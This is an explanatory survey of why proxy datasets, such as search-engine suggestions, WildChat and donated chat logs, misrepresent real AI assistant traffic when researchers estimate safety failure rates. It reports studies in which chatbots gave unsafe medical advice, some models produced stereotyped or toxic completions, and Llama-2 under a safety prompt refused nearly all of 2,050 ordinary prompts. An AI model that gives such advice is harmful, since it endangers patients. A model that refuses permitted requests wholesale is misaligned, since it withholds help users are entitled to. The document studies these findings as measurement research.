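# Representativeness biases in stand-ins for real AI assistant traffic

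## What it means for a sample of conversations to be unrepresentative

The production traffic of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of its conversations with real users, which the company that runs it can store. These conversations are the most direct evidence of how often the assistant gives dangerous advice, misleads a user or encourages someone in a delusion. A sample of conversations is representative for a given question if it gives roughly the same answer as the full traffic would. Researchers outside the companies can seldom sample production traffic, so they study other conversations instead. Whether their findings apply to production traffic depends on how the conversations they study differ from it.

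### Why outsiders need substitutes

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of fiction written with chatbots, complains that the companies that own the models also own the usage data and guard it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that usage data was among the topics they were least open about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also changed its indicators and added companies.

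Outside researchers can sometimes study real traffic, but only under conditions. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, drew on 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website. The Stanford team wrote the questions, and Anthropic's staff ran them through an internal tool that groups and summarises conversations. The team received statistics on 891 clusters but could not examine any single conversation. In the European Union, regulation may also give researchers access. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The new duties include data access for vetted researchers, Search Engine Journal reports, and the law firm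 Slaughter and May, in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, gives January 2027 as the deadline. It is not yet clear whether those researchers will get conversation texts or only statistics.

In the meantime outsiders rely on proxy sources, meaning any data used in place of production traffic to study or test an assistant. Five kinds are common:

- Search suggestions are the completions that a search engine offers as someone types, and researchers turn them into prompts.
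- Public and donated chat logs come from people who agreed to a release, posted their chats, or exported their own history and gave it to researchers, a practice called data donation that in Europe can rest on the legal right to a copy of one's data, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains.
- Model-comparison sites let visitors put a question to competing models and vote for the better answer.
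- Aggregate company reports give counts and categories from private logs without the transcripts.
- Simulated users are language models that play the human side of a conversation, often from a written persona.

### The target population

To judge a proxy source, we need to know what claim it has to support. The target population of a safety claim is the full set of users and conversations the claim is about, and claims that sound similar can have very different target populations.

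The claim that ChatGPT rarely helps anyone plan violence covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, but even OpenAI's own researchers have studied only part of that population. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They excluded users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and they say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. Users with something to hide may well prefer Temporary Chats, so a sample without them could understate how often ChatGPT helps people plan violence.

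A claim that chatbots in general have become safer for suicidal users is broader, because it covers every assistant, including companion apps and models that people run on their own computers, where no company has a log of the conversations.

Other claims concern everything a model writes, whether a person or a piece of software sent the prompt. Software sends prompts through a programming interface (API), and one program can send the same template thousands of times. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found such traffic in a late release of WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free use of a chatbot in exchange for their transcripts, and dropped the affected months. That was sensible for a study of how people use assistants, but a researcher estimating how often a model produces malware for any requester would have reason to keep them.

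The claim must also specify a unit, such as users, conversations or responses. In the same WildChat release, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found what looks like a single operator's automated agent, responsible for an estimated 200,000 transcripts or more. This operator is a negligible share of users but accounts for more conversations than all the occasional visitors from some countries. The unit can also be unclear in company documents. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points to Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which counted four harmful cases among 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The published figure therefore doesn't show how often responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

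Evaluators face the same choice with fixed sets of test questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a test's questions from accuracy across all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the test's questions without differing significantly across all similar questions.

### Four ways a sample goes wrong

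A source has a **coverage gap** when some people or kinds of conversation cannot appear in it at all. Shao and colleagues' data come from the Claude.ai chatbot and exclude Anthropic's agentic products, in which the assistant carries out multi-step work with files and other software. Collecting ten times as many chatbot conversations would still not capture a case of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, deleting the wrong folder.

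**Self-selection.** A sample can also be biased because people choose whether to take part or which of their conversations to include. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing role-play and very short chats. It warns that the donors decided what to share, so they could leave out anything embarrassing. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, note that public sharing may favour certain users, and certain conversations from each of them. Self-selection can also make harmful conversations overrepresented. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), researchers solicited chat logs from people who reported psychological harm, so damaging conversations make up a far larger share of that sample than of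 ordinary use.

People who know that others will read their chats may also write differently. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) raises this objection to WildChat, whose users agree to publication before they type anything. Even a sample of representative users may therefore contain unrepresentative conversations.

**Filtering before release.** Whoever holds the data may remove part of it before anyone else sees it. Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total, before giving the Stanford team any statistics. Researchers often filter again. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from WildChat and excluded conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, most of them attempts to get around the model's safeguards and requests for sexual material. These filters are defensible because neither study set out to measure misuse. But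 a safety researcher who reuses the filtered data will be missing many of the requests most likely to produce a harmful answer.

**Age.** The first large WildChat release ends in May 2024, and its users were mostly talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People ask more of an assistant once it can do more, so those conversations contain little of the delegated, tool-heavy work of late 2026. Even a few months may matter. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates week by week and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in what users asked explain only some of the variation, perhaps little of it.

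### How the mix of users changes a failure rate

All four problems can distort a failure rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant does a specified undesired thing. Divide the traffic into groups that do not overlap. The overall rate is the sum, over the groups, of each group's share of the traffic times the failure rate within it:

*overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + … + (shareₖ × rateₖ)*

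A wrong mix of users can distort measured failure rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose ordinary users account for 90% of real conversations and users in distress for 10%, but the proxy source has 99% and 1%. Model A fails in 0.1% of conversations with ordinary users and 2% of those with distressed users. Model B fails in 0.2% and 0.5%, respectively.

| | Ordinary users | Distressed users | Real traffic (90% and 10%) | Proxy source (99% and 1%) |
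|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% | 0.12% |
| Model B | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.23% | 0.20% |

For model A in real traffic, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. In the proxy, it is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.12%, so the proxy understates A's rate by a factor of 2.4. This factor is the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. B's error is only about 1.1, so A looks safer than B in the proxy even though B is safer in real traffic.

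The proxy underestimates A's failure rate by more than B's because the size of the error depends on the model as well as on the sample. The proxy's share of distressed users is 9 percentage points too low. Multiplying that by the 1.9-point gap between A's two failure rates gives the 0.17 points missing from A's estimate. B's gap is only 0.3 points, so the same shortage lowers its estimate by less than 0.03 points. A model that failed equally often with everyone would get a correct estimate from any mix of users. A skewed proxy most distorts the estimates for models that treat some group much worse than the rest, and these are often the models a safety researcher most wants to catch.

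Removing a small share of conversations can have a large effect for the same reason. Suppose a company removes 4% of its conversations before release. If the assistant failed in 5% of the removed conversations and 0.1% of the rest, the failure rate across all traffic is about 0.3%, three times the rate in the released data.

If researchers know the true shares, they can repair some of this by reweighting, which means counting some records more than others until the sample matches the target population. Reweighting can't fix a coverage gap, because a sample with no distressed users has no records of them to count more heavily. It also assumes that the distressed users in the proxy resemble those in real traffic. The invented example makes the same assumption by giving each model the same failure rate within a group in both columns. People in crisis who agree to publish their chats may be calmer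 or more guarded than those who would never agree, in which case the rates within the group are wrong as well as its share.

### No failures in the sample

Sometimes a tester reads a whole sample and finds no failures. Surgeons are in the same position when they report a run of operations without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a formula now known as the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has not happened in *N* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*N*, provided that *N* is above about 30.

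Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance that *N* independent, randomly drawn conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*N*. If the true rate were higher than this, a sample of *N* conversations would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

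Kaur applies the rule to AI safety tests. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests), the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. This result is informative but modest, because a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still pass the whole test 59% of the time. Very rare failures are much harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations with no failures would only establish a limit of three in a million, thirty times the actual rate.

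All of this assumes random draws from the target population. If the sample comes from a different population, the calculated limit applies to that population's failure rate instead. Suppose that a model never fails with ordinary users and fails in 2% of conversations with distressed ones, who again make up a tenth of real traffic. Its true failure rate is 0.2%. A proxy source with no distressed users will show no failures at any sample size, and after 10,000 conversations the rule of three will give a limit of 0.03%, nearly seven times too low. Collecting more conversations from the same source will only push the limit further below the true rate. Kaur makes the general point that failures may be confined to inputs that the test almost never samples but that make up almost all real use, so a test with no failures places no upper limit on the real rate unless something else links the test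 to real use.

Kaur also tried to measure how much tests differ from real use by comparing two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public demonstration and model-comparison site, so the "deployment" side was itself a proxy source. Kaur acknowledges that the dataset represents only ordinary use and leaves open how close the test prompts are to real attacks.

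Conversations in a sample may also not be independent, because test writers produce many prompts from one template and one person can contribute many conversations to a log. If each cluster has *m* members whose outcomes correlate by ρ, the sample carries roughly as much information as an independent sample smaller by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 25 conversations per user and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 10,000 conversations carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

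### Finding failures, ranking models, estimating rates

How representative a sample has to be depends on what a researcher uses it for. Williams and colleagues test their forecasts of a new model's behaviour in three ways that match the main uses. They check whether they missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether they correctly predicted which kinds would become more or less common, and how close the predicted rates came to the real ones. They regard the last as the most ambitious.

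Finding failures requires the least representativeness. One transcript in which an assistant coaches a user through self-harm proves that this can happen, wherever the transcript came from. A skewed sample may even work better, and researchers who want to understand delusional conversations do well to look for people who have had them. But they cannot use that sample to estimate how often such conversations occur. Similarly, drug regulators' official guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to classify how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that none exist if the source leaves out the kinds of conversations where they would occur.

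Ranking two models sometimes requires knowing roughly what mix of users they serve. If one model fails less often than the other in every group, it will rank higher under any mix, provided that the sample is large enough and its conversations within each group are typical. If each model does better with a different group, the ranking can depend on the mix. In the invented example, A and B have equal overall failure rates when distressed users account for 6.25% of conversations, and A is safer below that share while B is safer above it. A researcher who could establish that the true share is between 8% and 15% would know to prefer B without knowing the exact share.

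To estimate the rate itself, however, a sample must have the right share of every group in which the model behaves differently, and typical conversations within each group. A company or regulator needs this estimate to judge how many people a fault affects. Over 100 million conversations, model A's true rate means 290,000 failures, but anyone relying on the proxy would expect about 119,000.

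## Search suggestions: prompts taken from what people type into search engines

When anyone types "how do I get rid of" into a search box, the engine suggests ways to finish the sentence. Researchers were turning such suggestions into question sets years before ChatGPT existed. The questions mostly keep the wording of ordinary people, but they have passed through several filters, starting with the search company's own.

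### How a query becomes a suggestion

The simplest autocomplete system stores past queries in a tree of letters, follows the branch that matches what the user has typed, and shows the most popular endings. For *AmazonQAC*, Everaert, Patki and colleagues (2024) built one from Amazon shopping searches and found that its ten suggestions included the shopper's eventual query 25% of the time.

Commercial engines such as Google also use the language of the query, the user's location and past searches, and trending interest. Someone typing "driving test" in California sees different suggestions from someone in Ontario, and a query about a topic in the news can displace a more common one. For long queries, Google may predict only the next portion of the search, using phrases that are common elsewhere, so hardly anyone may have typed the full suggestion. Google warns against treating suggestions as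 a list of the most common queries.

Suggestions also influence what people search for. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) describes a feedback loop in which users click on a shocking suggestion and the log of those clicks then supports showing it again. Hiemstra cites an estimate that about 10% fewer people asked "are Jews evil" in the year after Google stopped suggesting it. Outsiders can also exploit the loop, and one study Hiemstra cites found hundreds of thousands of manipulated terms.

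### What search companies take out

Courts ordered some of the removals. In 2010 a French appeals court ordered Google to stop suggesting the French word for "scam" after the name of a distance-learning company, and rejected Google's defence that users had typed it themselves. Hiemstra reports that Google lost similar cases in Italy and Japan.

Google now tries to automatically block predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and its staff remove others that get through, along with close variations. Its rules also exclude potentially hazardous health claims and sensitive or disparaging terms attached to named people. Google admits that its caution about names also blocks some harmless predictions. People can still type any of these queries in full, but a researcher who collects suggestions will not see those searches.

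*A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) gives a sense of how much search suggestions leave out. In November 2023 the researchers typed "Why are … so" with the names of 146 social groups. Google returned nothing for any of the seven groups defined by sexual orientation, while Baidu, the Chinese search engine, returned suggestions for five of them. Google also offered suggestions for only 9 of 30 ethnic and racial groups. An empty list could mean that few people had asked, though that is hard to believe of "gay people". The researchers also tried two Chinese phrasings of the same question on Baidu. Each produced nearly 1,200 suggestions, but only 579 appeared in both sets, so the sample depends heavily on the researcher's wording.

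The result is a moderated list of mostly frequent queries. It doesn't identify users, so a researcher can't tell who asked a question or whether the same person asked several. It also has no follow-up turns, and no counts for weighting queries by how often people searched them. Search companies do hold such information, and Amazon's release includes session identifiers, times and popularity counts. But Amazon still dropped any search that came from fewer than four sessions, and used a language model to flag inappropriate or personal ones.

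### From trivia questions to medical advice

For *GooAQ* (2021), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities typed question words such as "who" and "where" into Google, collected the suggested completions, and then entered the beginnings of those to get longer ones. In six months they gathered about 5 million questions, with an average length of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept only the roughly 3 million that Google both suggested and answered directly. According to the paper, Berant and colleagues used a similar strategy in 2013 to produce WebQuestions. Researchers used both sets to test whether software could answer questions correctly, and short, popular, answerable questions suited that purpose well.

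Google released HealthSearchQA, a medical dataset of this kind. Its makers entered medical conditions and symptoms into a search engine and collected the commonly searched questions it returned. Google used the set to test its medical model Med-PaLM 2. The instructions in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) describe the questions as "common consumer search queries about health".

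A later safety study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), took 91 of its 222 questions from HealthSearchQA and gathered the other 131 by the same method. All of the questions therefore come from a search engine, and nobody knows how many of the people who typed them were patients, although the title calls them "patient-posed". In late 2024, the researchers pasted each question, with nothing added, into the public versions of four chatbots. Doctors then judged the 888 replies, one doctor per question, without knowing which chatbot had written which reply.

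They rated 21.6% of replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as problematic, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama. The share of unsafe replies, meaning those that could harm someone who followed them, ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. When asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water or herbal tea without asking the child's age, and both can kill an infant. Newer models have replaced all four.

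Draelos and colleagues estimate that if chatbots receive 43 million medical questions a month, even a 5% rate would mean more than 2 million unsafe answers. This calculation needs a representative sample, but theirs was not representative. They chose only questions that ask for advice, because those carry the most risk, and left out questions such as whether adults can catch hand-foot-and-mouth disease from a child. They also set the share of questions about babies and children at a third, and counted each question once however often people ask it. The most common fault was failing to ask for information that a doctor would want. In a real conversation, the user might have volunteered it, or the chatbot might have asked later. The true number of unsafe answers could be well above or below 2 million.

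### One suggestion as a conversation

One of the 222 questions was "How can I quickly lower my blood pressure?" Gemini's reply recommended potassium-rich foods, and the reviewing doctor objected that these can harm people who have kidney disease or take certain medicines.

A chatbot user with the same worry might write something like this invented message: "My dad is 74 and his blood pressure has been around 180 over 100 since this morning. He's on spironolactone for his heart and his kidneys aren't great. He won't go to hospital after what happened to my mum there. Is there anything in the house that would bring it down?" After the first reply, she mentions that he took an extra tablet an hour ago and asks whether he could switch to low-sodium salt, which often contains potassium. Later she says he feels weak and asks if it can wait until Monday.

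The search suggestion has lost:

- the patient's age, and the fact that someone else is asking for him
- the blood pressure reading and how long it has lasted, which bear on the urgency
- the medicine and the kidney trouble, which turn a doubtful tip into a dangerous one
- the refusal to go to hospital, which puts pressure on the assistant to offer a home remedy
- the extra tablet, the salt and the new symptom, all of which come up only after the assistant has started giving advice.

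A model might do better with the long version because it contains facts that a doctor would otherwise have to ask for. It might also do worse, by giving the answer the daughter pleads for or by failing to account for the spironolactone when she asks about salt. A test that uses only the suggestion can't distinguish a model that would handle this conversation well from one that wouldn't.

### Borrowing the form of the search box

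Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, wrote their own half-typed queries instead of collecting search suggestions. They combined 12 openings, such as "Why are" and "What should", with the names of 171 social groups and had language models finish the sentences. This avoids the search companies' moderation. Google's autocomplete gave Liu and colleagues no suggestions about gay people, but Leidinger and Rogers could still write prompts about them.

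The researchers gave the roughly 2,050 prompts to seven small open-weight chat models that were widely used in March 2024, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction) to behave safely. They measured how often each model refused, then used a classifier trained on implicit hate speech to count how many of its other replies were marked as toxic. Two further classifiers scored the sentiment of the replies and their "regard", or how favourably they present the group. Finally, the researchers removed the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a user's message, so that the models continued the text as an autocomplete engine would.

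| Model | Refusals | Refusals with safety prompt | Toxic replies | Toxic replies with safety prompt | Toxic replies without chat template or safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 71.6% | 98.7% | 1 | 2 | 136 |
| Mistral | 62.0% | 45.2% | 6 | 3 | 148 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40.4% | 26.6% | 1 | 8 | 106 |
| Zephyr | 18.3% | 15.6% | 6 | 7 | 146 |
| Sailor | 8.4% | 9.5% | 12 | 60 | 148 |
| Starling | 7.0% | 24.3% | 0 | 1 | 155 |
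| Falcon | 0% | 0% | 162 | 222 | 90 |

Refusing often and avoiding toxic replies were separate behaviors. Starling seldom refused, yet none of its replies counted as toxic. It also had the highest sentiment and regard scores, while Falcon had the lowest. Falcon sometimes completed a sentence with a stereotype and then hedged, for example by calling Asian mothers strict and adding that the topic was controversial. With the safety prompt, Llama-2 refused almost everything, but Mistral and Qwen refused less, and Sailor's toxic replies rose fivefold.

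Prompts about peoples and ethnicities drew the most refusals and also the most toxic replies. Leidinger and Rogers found this surprising, because search engines moderate suggestions about ethnicity and sexual orientation especially heavily. The averages also hid some weaknesses. Llama-2 and Mistral did fairly well on race and on gender separately but much less well on negative associations with Black women.

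The last column matters most for using search-style prompts as a proxy source. Six of the seven models gave at most 12 toxic replies with the template and more than 100 without it, although the prompts were worded the same. We therefore can't infer much about how a model behaves in a chat window from how it completes text.

The refusal figures are rough. The researchers detected the refusals in the table by matching a list of stock phrases, which gave Mistral a refusal rate of 62%. Their other method, a classifier, gave 37%. Replies also stopped after 20 tokens, which left little room to correct a bad start. Because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, the counts can't show how often real users would get such replies.

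### Search queries for a search engine's AI

Search queries are a better stand-in for real traffic when the system under test is a search engine. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) put 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy to Google in April 2025. AI Overviews are generated summaries shown above the search results, and Featured Snippets are passages Google extracts from a web page.

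Hu and colleagues took their queries from ORCAS rather than from autocomplete. ORCAS is a public collection of 10.4 million Bing queries whose publishers had already removed rare and offensive ones. Hu and colleagues searched it for words such as "baby" and "pregnant", discarded queries of one or two words, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, such as those about animals or celebrities. From the properly formed questions that remained, they selected up to 100 of each grammatical type for each topic, 1,037 in all. They wrote the other 471 by rewording 157 yes-or-no questions in neutral, positive and negative forms, for instance by asking whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants.

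An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions and a snippet for 33%. Where both appeared, they were inconsistent in about a third of cases, mostly because they gave different numbers, such as ages or durations. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets included advice to consult a health professional, although Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need that advice. The overviews' answers did not shift to match a question's positive or negative wording.

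These percentages, like failure rates, depend on the mix of questions. Conflicting numbers occurred in 57% of the pairs of answers to "when" questions but far less often in answers to yes-or-no questions. The quotas and the rewording raised the share of yes-or-no questions from 28% in the original pool to about 44% in the final set. The audit shows that Google gives conflicting advice on everyday questions about infants, but parents may encounter such conflicts at a higher or lower rate than the headline figure.

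### How chatbot prompts differ from searches

In *Quriosity*, Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) compared questions people ask search engines with questions they ask chatbots. They used language models to classify 4,500 questions from public sets of Google and Bing queries and 4,500 from two public chatbot collections, ShareGPT and WildChat.

| Share of questions | Search engines | Chatbots |
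|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | 76.5% | 14.5% |
| Creating something new | 0.4% | 38.2% |
| Computer science | 6.8% | 45.1% |
| Health and medicine | 28.0% | 2.7% |

Reweighting would not make searches a good substitute for chats, as the creative requests show. Only about 16 of the 4,500 search questions asked for something new to be created, so each would have to be counted roughly a hundred times to match the chatbot share. Even then, they would still be the kind of creative request that people make of a search engine.

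The real differences are probably larger in some respects, because Ceraolo and colleagues removed much of what is distinctive about chats. They kept only the first question of each conversation, dropped non-English questions and had a model shorten anything over 30 words. But the chatbot questions come from early users who shared their conversations or agreed to have them published, so the computer science figure may be too high for today's users and the health figure too low.

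*The Use of Generative Search Engines for Knowledge Work and Complex Tasks* (Suri, Counts and colleagues, 2024) also found that people brought more complex tasks and more knowledge work to Bing's chatbot than to Bing Search. Search queries are probably closest to the prompts of occasional users, since Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* describes light users as treating Bing Chat much like a traditional search engine. But *Search Arena* (2025) classed only 19.3% of prompts as factual lookups, even though they came from a site for comparing chatbots that can search the web.

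People also phrase the same need differently for a chatbot than for a search engine. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023) gave two groups the same search tasks, and the group using ChatGPT wrote significantly longer queries. In a similar experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024) asked people to work out where a picture was taken. Their queries averaged 4.2 words with a search engine and 6.1 with a chatbot, and they phrased 17% of search engine queries as questions, compared with 73% of chatbot queries. Since the task was the same, these gaps come from the tool. When assistants now search the web themselves, they turn a wordy prompt into several queries with far fewer terms, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026).

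None of this work measures whether a chatbot fails more often on one kind of prompt than on the other, which is what a safety researcher would most like to know.

### Where suggestions help

Search suggestions are a poor source of prompts for much of what people do with assistants. Few people ask a search engine to draft a letter or debug a program, and role-play requires a partner who replies. Someone may search for ways to stop drinking without typing out what happened last night, as they might to a chatbot. Dangerous requests can be missing both because too few people make them and because the search company blocks them, so finding no failures on a set of suggestions is almost no evidence of how an assistant handles such requests. There are probably also few suggestions in languages with few speakers online.

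But search suggestions are easy to collect and up to date. Liu and colleagues needed only a short program that posed as an anonymous user, and Google's suggestions change with the news. People using a search box also aren't writing for researchers, whereas WildChat users have agreed to have their conversations published. The method needs no permission from OpenAI or Anthropic, though a test of Gemini that relies on Google's suggestions still depends on choices made by Gemini's own developer.

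The method works best for finding failures on common questions, because a question has to be fairly common to become a suggestion. Draelos and colleagues found that all four chatbots gave problematic answers about bleeding in pregnancy, but they cannot say how many people received unsafe advice.

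## WildChat: a free chatbot in exchange for the transcripts

Unlike search suggestions, WildChat contains whole conversations. Researchers from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and three universities built the dataset, and others have since used it to study chatbot users, train models and build benchmarks.

### How the collection worked

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe connecting two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to simple chat pages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The pages were free and required no account. Before they could start typing, visitors had to accept an agreement about how the researchers would collect, use and share the data, and then a second message asking for consent to publication.

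The server recorded every message and reply, along with the visitor's IP address and some browser details. Visitors had no accounts, so the researchers had to piece the conversations together afterwards. Each request to the model contained the conversation so far, so they linked records whose histories, IP addresses and browser details matched. They relaxed the address requirement where necessary, because some people's IP addresses changed partway through a conversation.

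This turned 2.7 million exchanges into 1,054,528 conversations. The researchers kept 14,743 for a benchmark and released the other 1,039,785, which run from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024. About three-quarters are with GPT-3.5.

Before the release, software removed names, phone numbers and other personal details. The researchers also replaced each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. Anyone using the data can see which conversations came from the same address, and from which country and state, without learning the address itself. The first release has 204,736 addresses. This only approximates the number of people, since an office may share one address and a person with a phone and a laptop may have several.

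The chatbot also differed slightly from ChatGPT. According to Ai2's project page, GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3 in WildChat but gave its version correctly on ChatGPT's website, possibly because the website adds hidden instructions. WildChat can't show failures that depend on those instructions.

### Who used it

Zhao and colleagues suspect that most of their users worked in or around IT, since few other people visit Hugging Face. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums. Anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, adds that the arrangement may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests two other groups: people who couldn't afford a subscription and people in countries where ChatGPT is banned. Users'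 locations fit the second suggestion, since Russia and China together account for 26% of their IP addresses and the United States for 22%.

Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of English conversations and found that only 6.7% were about coding, a smaller share than one would expect from an IT audience. A broad category of assistance and creative writing made up 61.9%.

A small number of very active users account for part of this. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that 34% of the English conversations in the first release asked for fiction, and that 2% of the users who asked for it produced more than 80% of those conversations. Counting only one conversation per user, which gives each user equal weight, lowered the share of fiction to 7.1%. A safety researcher who tests a model on a random sample of conversations will therefore be testing it heavily on fiction requests from a few users.

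### The later release and its toxicity filter

The chatbots stayed online, and a later release extends to the end of July 2025. *Bowling with ChatGPT* counts 4,743,336 conversations from 2.6 million addresses in the full version. The public version has 3,199,860. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), it leaves out 1.54 million conversations labelled toxic, about a third of the full version. Even the full version may not include everything people typed, since *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story prompts, reports that WildChat's creators have deleted some users' data at those users' request.

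In the first release, a conversation counts as toxic if either of two automatic classifiers flagged any turn in it. One classifier flagged 8.1% of user messages and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one had flagged and found that most were toxic. Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 89% fell into its sexual category. The same classifier flagged only 0.05% of turns for self-harm.

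The rule covers the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. If the later release follows the same rule, the public version omits conversations in which an innocent question received an abusive answer, which safety researchers would want to count. Because the filter selects conversations partly by the chatbot's replies, reweighting by topic or country can't correct the resulting bias.

The filter also removes a large share of the traffic. With the failure rates from the earlier made-up filtering example, removing a third of the traffic would make the overall failure rate look 17 times too low, compared with three times too low when 4% is removed.

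How much this matters depends on the failure being studied. A study of wrong tax advice would lose little, but a study of how often a model writes sexual content on request, or how often attempts to get around its safeguards succeed, would lose most of its cases. The effect on studies of self-harm is hard to guess, because despairing messages may contain nothing that a toxicity classifier would flag.

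Pornography is rarer in WildChat's public version than in a mainstream product. Researchers who sorted conversations by main subject labelled 0.4% of those from WildChat's occasional users as adult, compared with 0.6% for occasional users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. *AI Fiction in the Wild* classed 10% of English conversations in the first release as explicit, but the definitions differ, and sorting by main subject may put erotic stories under creative writing. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* also found plenty of explicit material in WildChat, so nobody should treat the data as clean.

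### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

The Copilot figures come from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a rare comparison of WildChat with a company's private logs. Tomlinson works at Microsoft, and Hicke interned there. They mainly wanted to know whether people change how they use a chatbot as they gain experience.

They started with all conversations held through Copilot's English-language interface between January and September 2024. To concentrate on new users, they dropped everyone who had appeared in the first three months. They then drew two samples from the remaining six:

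- For a picture of overall traffic, they took about 1,000 random conversations from each day, 175,061 in all.
- To follow individuals, they took about 250 users who had been active on one day, 250 who had been active on two, and so on up to a group with 50 or more. This gave 11,905 users and all 812,650 of their conversations.

The second sample deliberately includes a far larger share of frequent users than Copilot has. A simple random sample would have consisted mostly of people who used it once or twice.

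Hicke and Tomlinson applied the same measures to the public version of WildChat, treating each hashed address as a user. They counted messages, measured sentence length and had GPT-4o-mini label each conversation's purpose and subject and whether the user's task was completed. The table gives the share of conversations with each purpose at the start and end of each study period (April to September 2024 for Copilot, spring 2023 to August 2024 for WildChat).

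| Purpose | Copilot, start | Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | almost none | almost none |

Lookups became less common in both WildChat and Copilot, but their shares are far apart. The two end columns are the fairest to compare because they are only about a month apart. By then, text generation accounted for more than half of WildChat and about an eighth of Copilot. A model that gets facts wrong but writes harmless stories would therefore look better in WildChat than in Copilot.

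WildChat is closer to the traffic of Copilot's most active users than to that of its least active, though it still differs noticeably from both. Hicke and Tomlinson divided Copilot users into those active on 1–10 days, 11–25 days and 26 or more days. They compared each group with WildChat using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they differ. WildChat's divergence from the least active group was 0.34 for purposes and 0.28 for subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.19 for the most active group.

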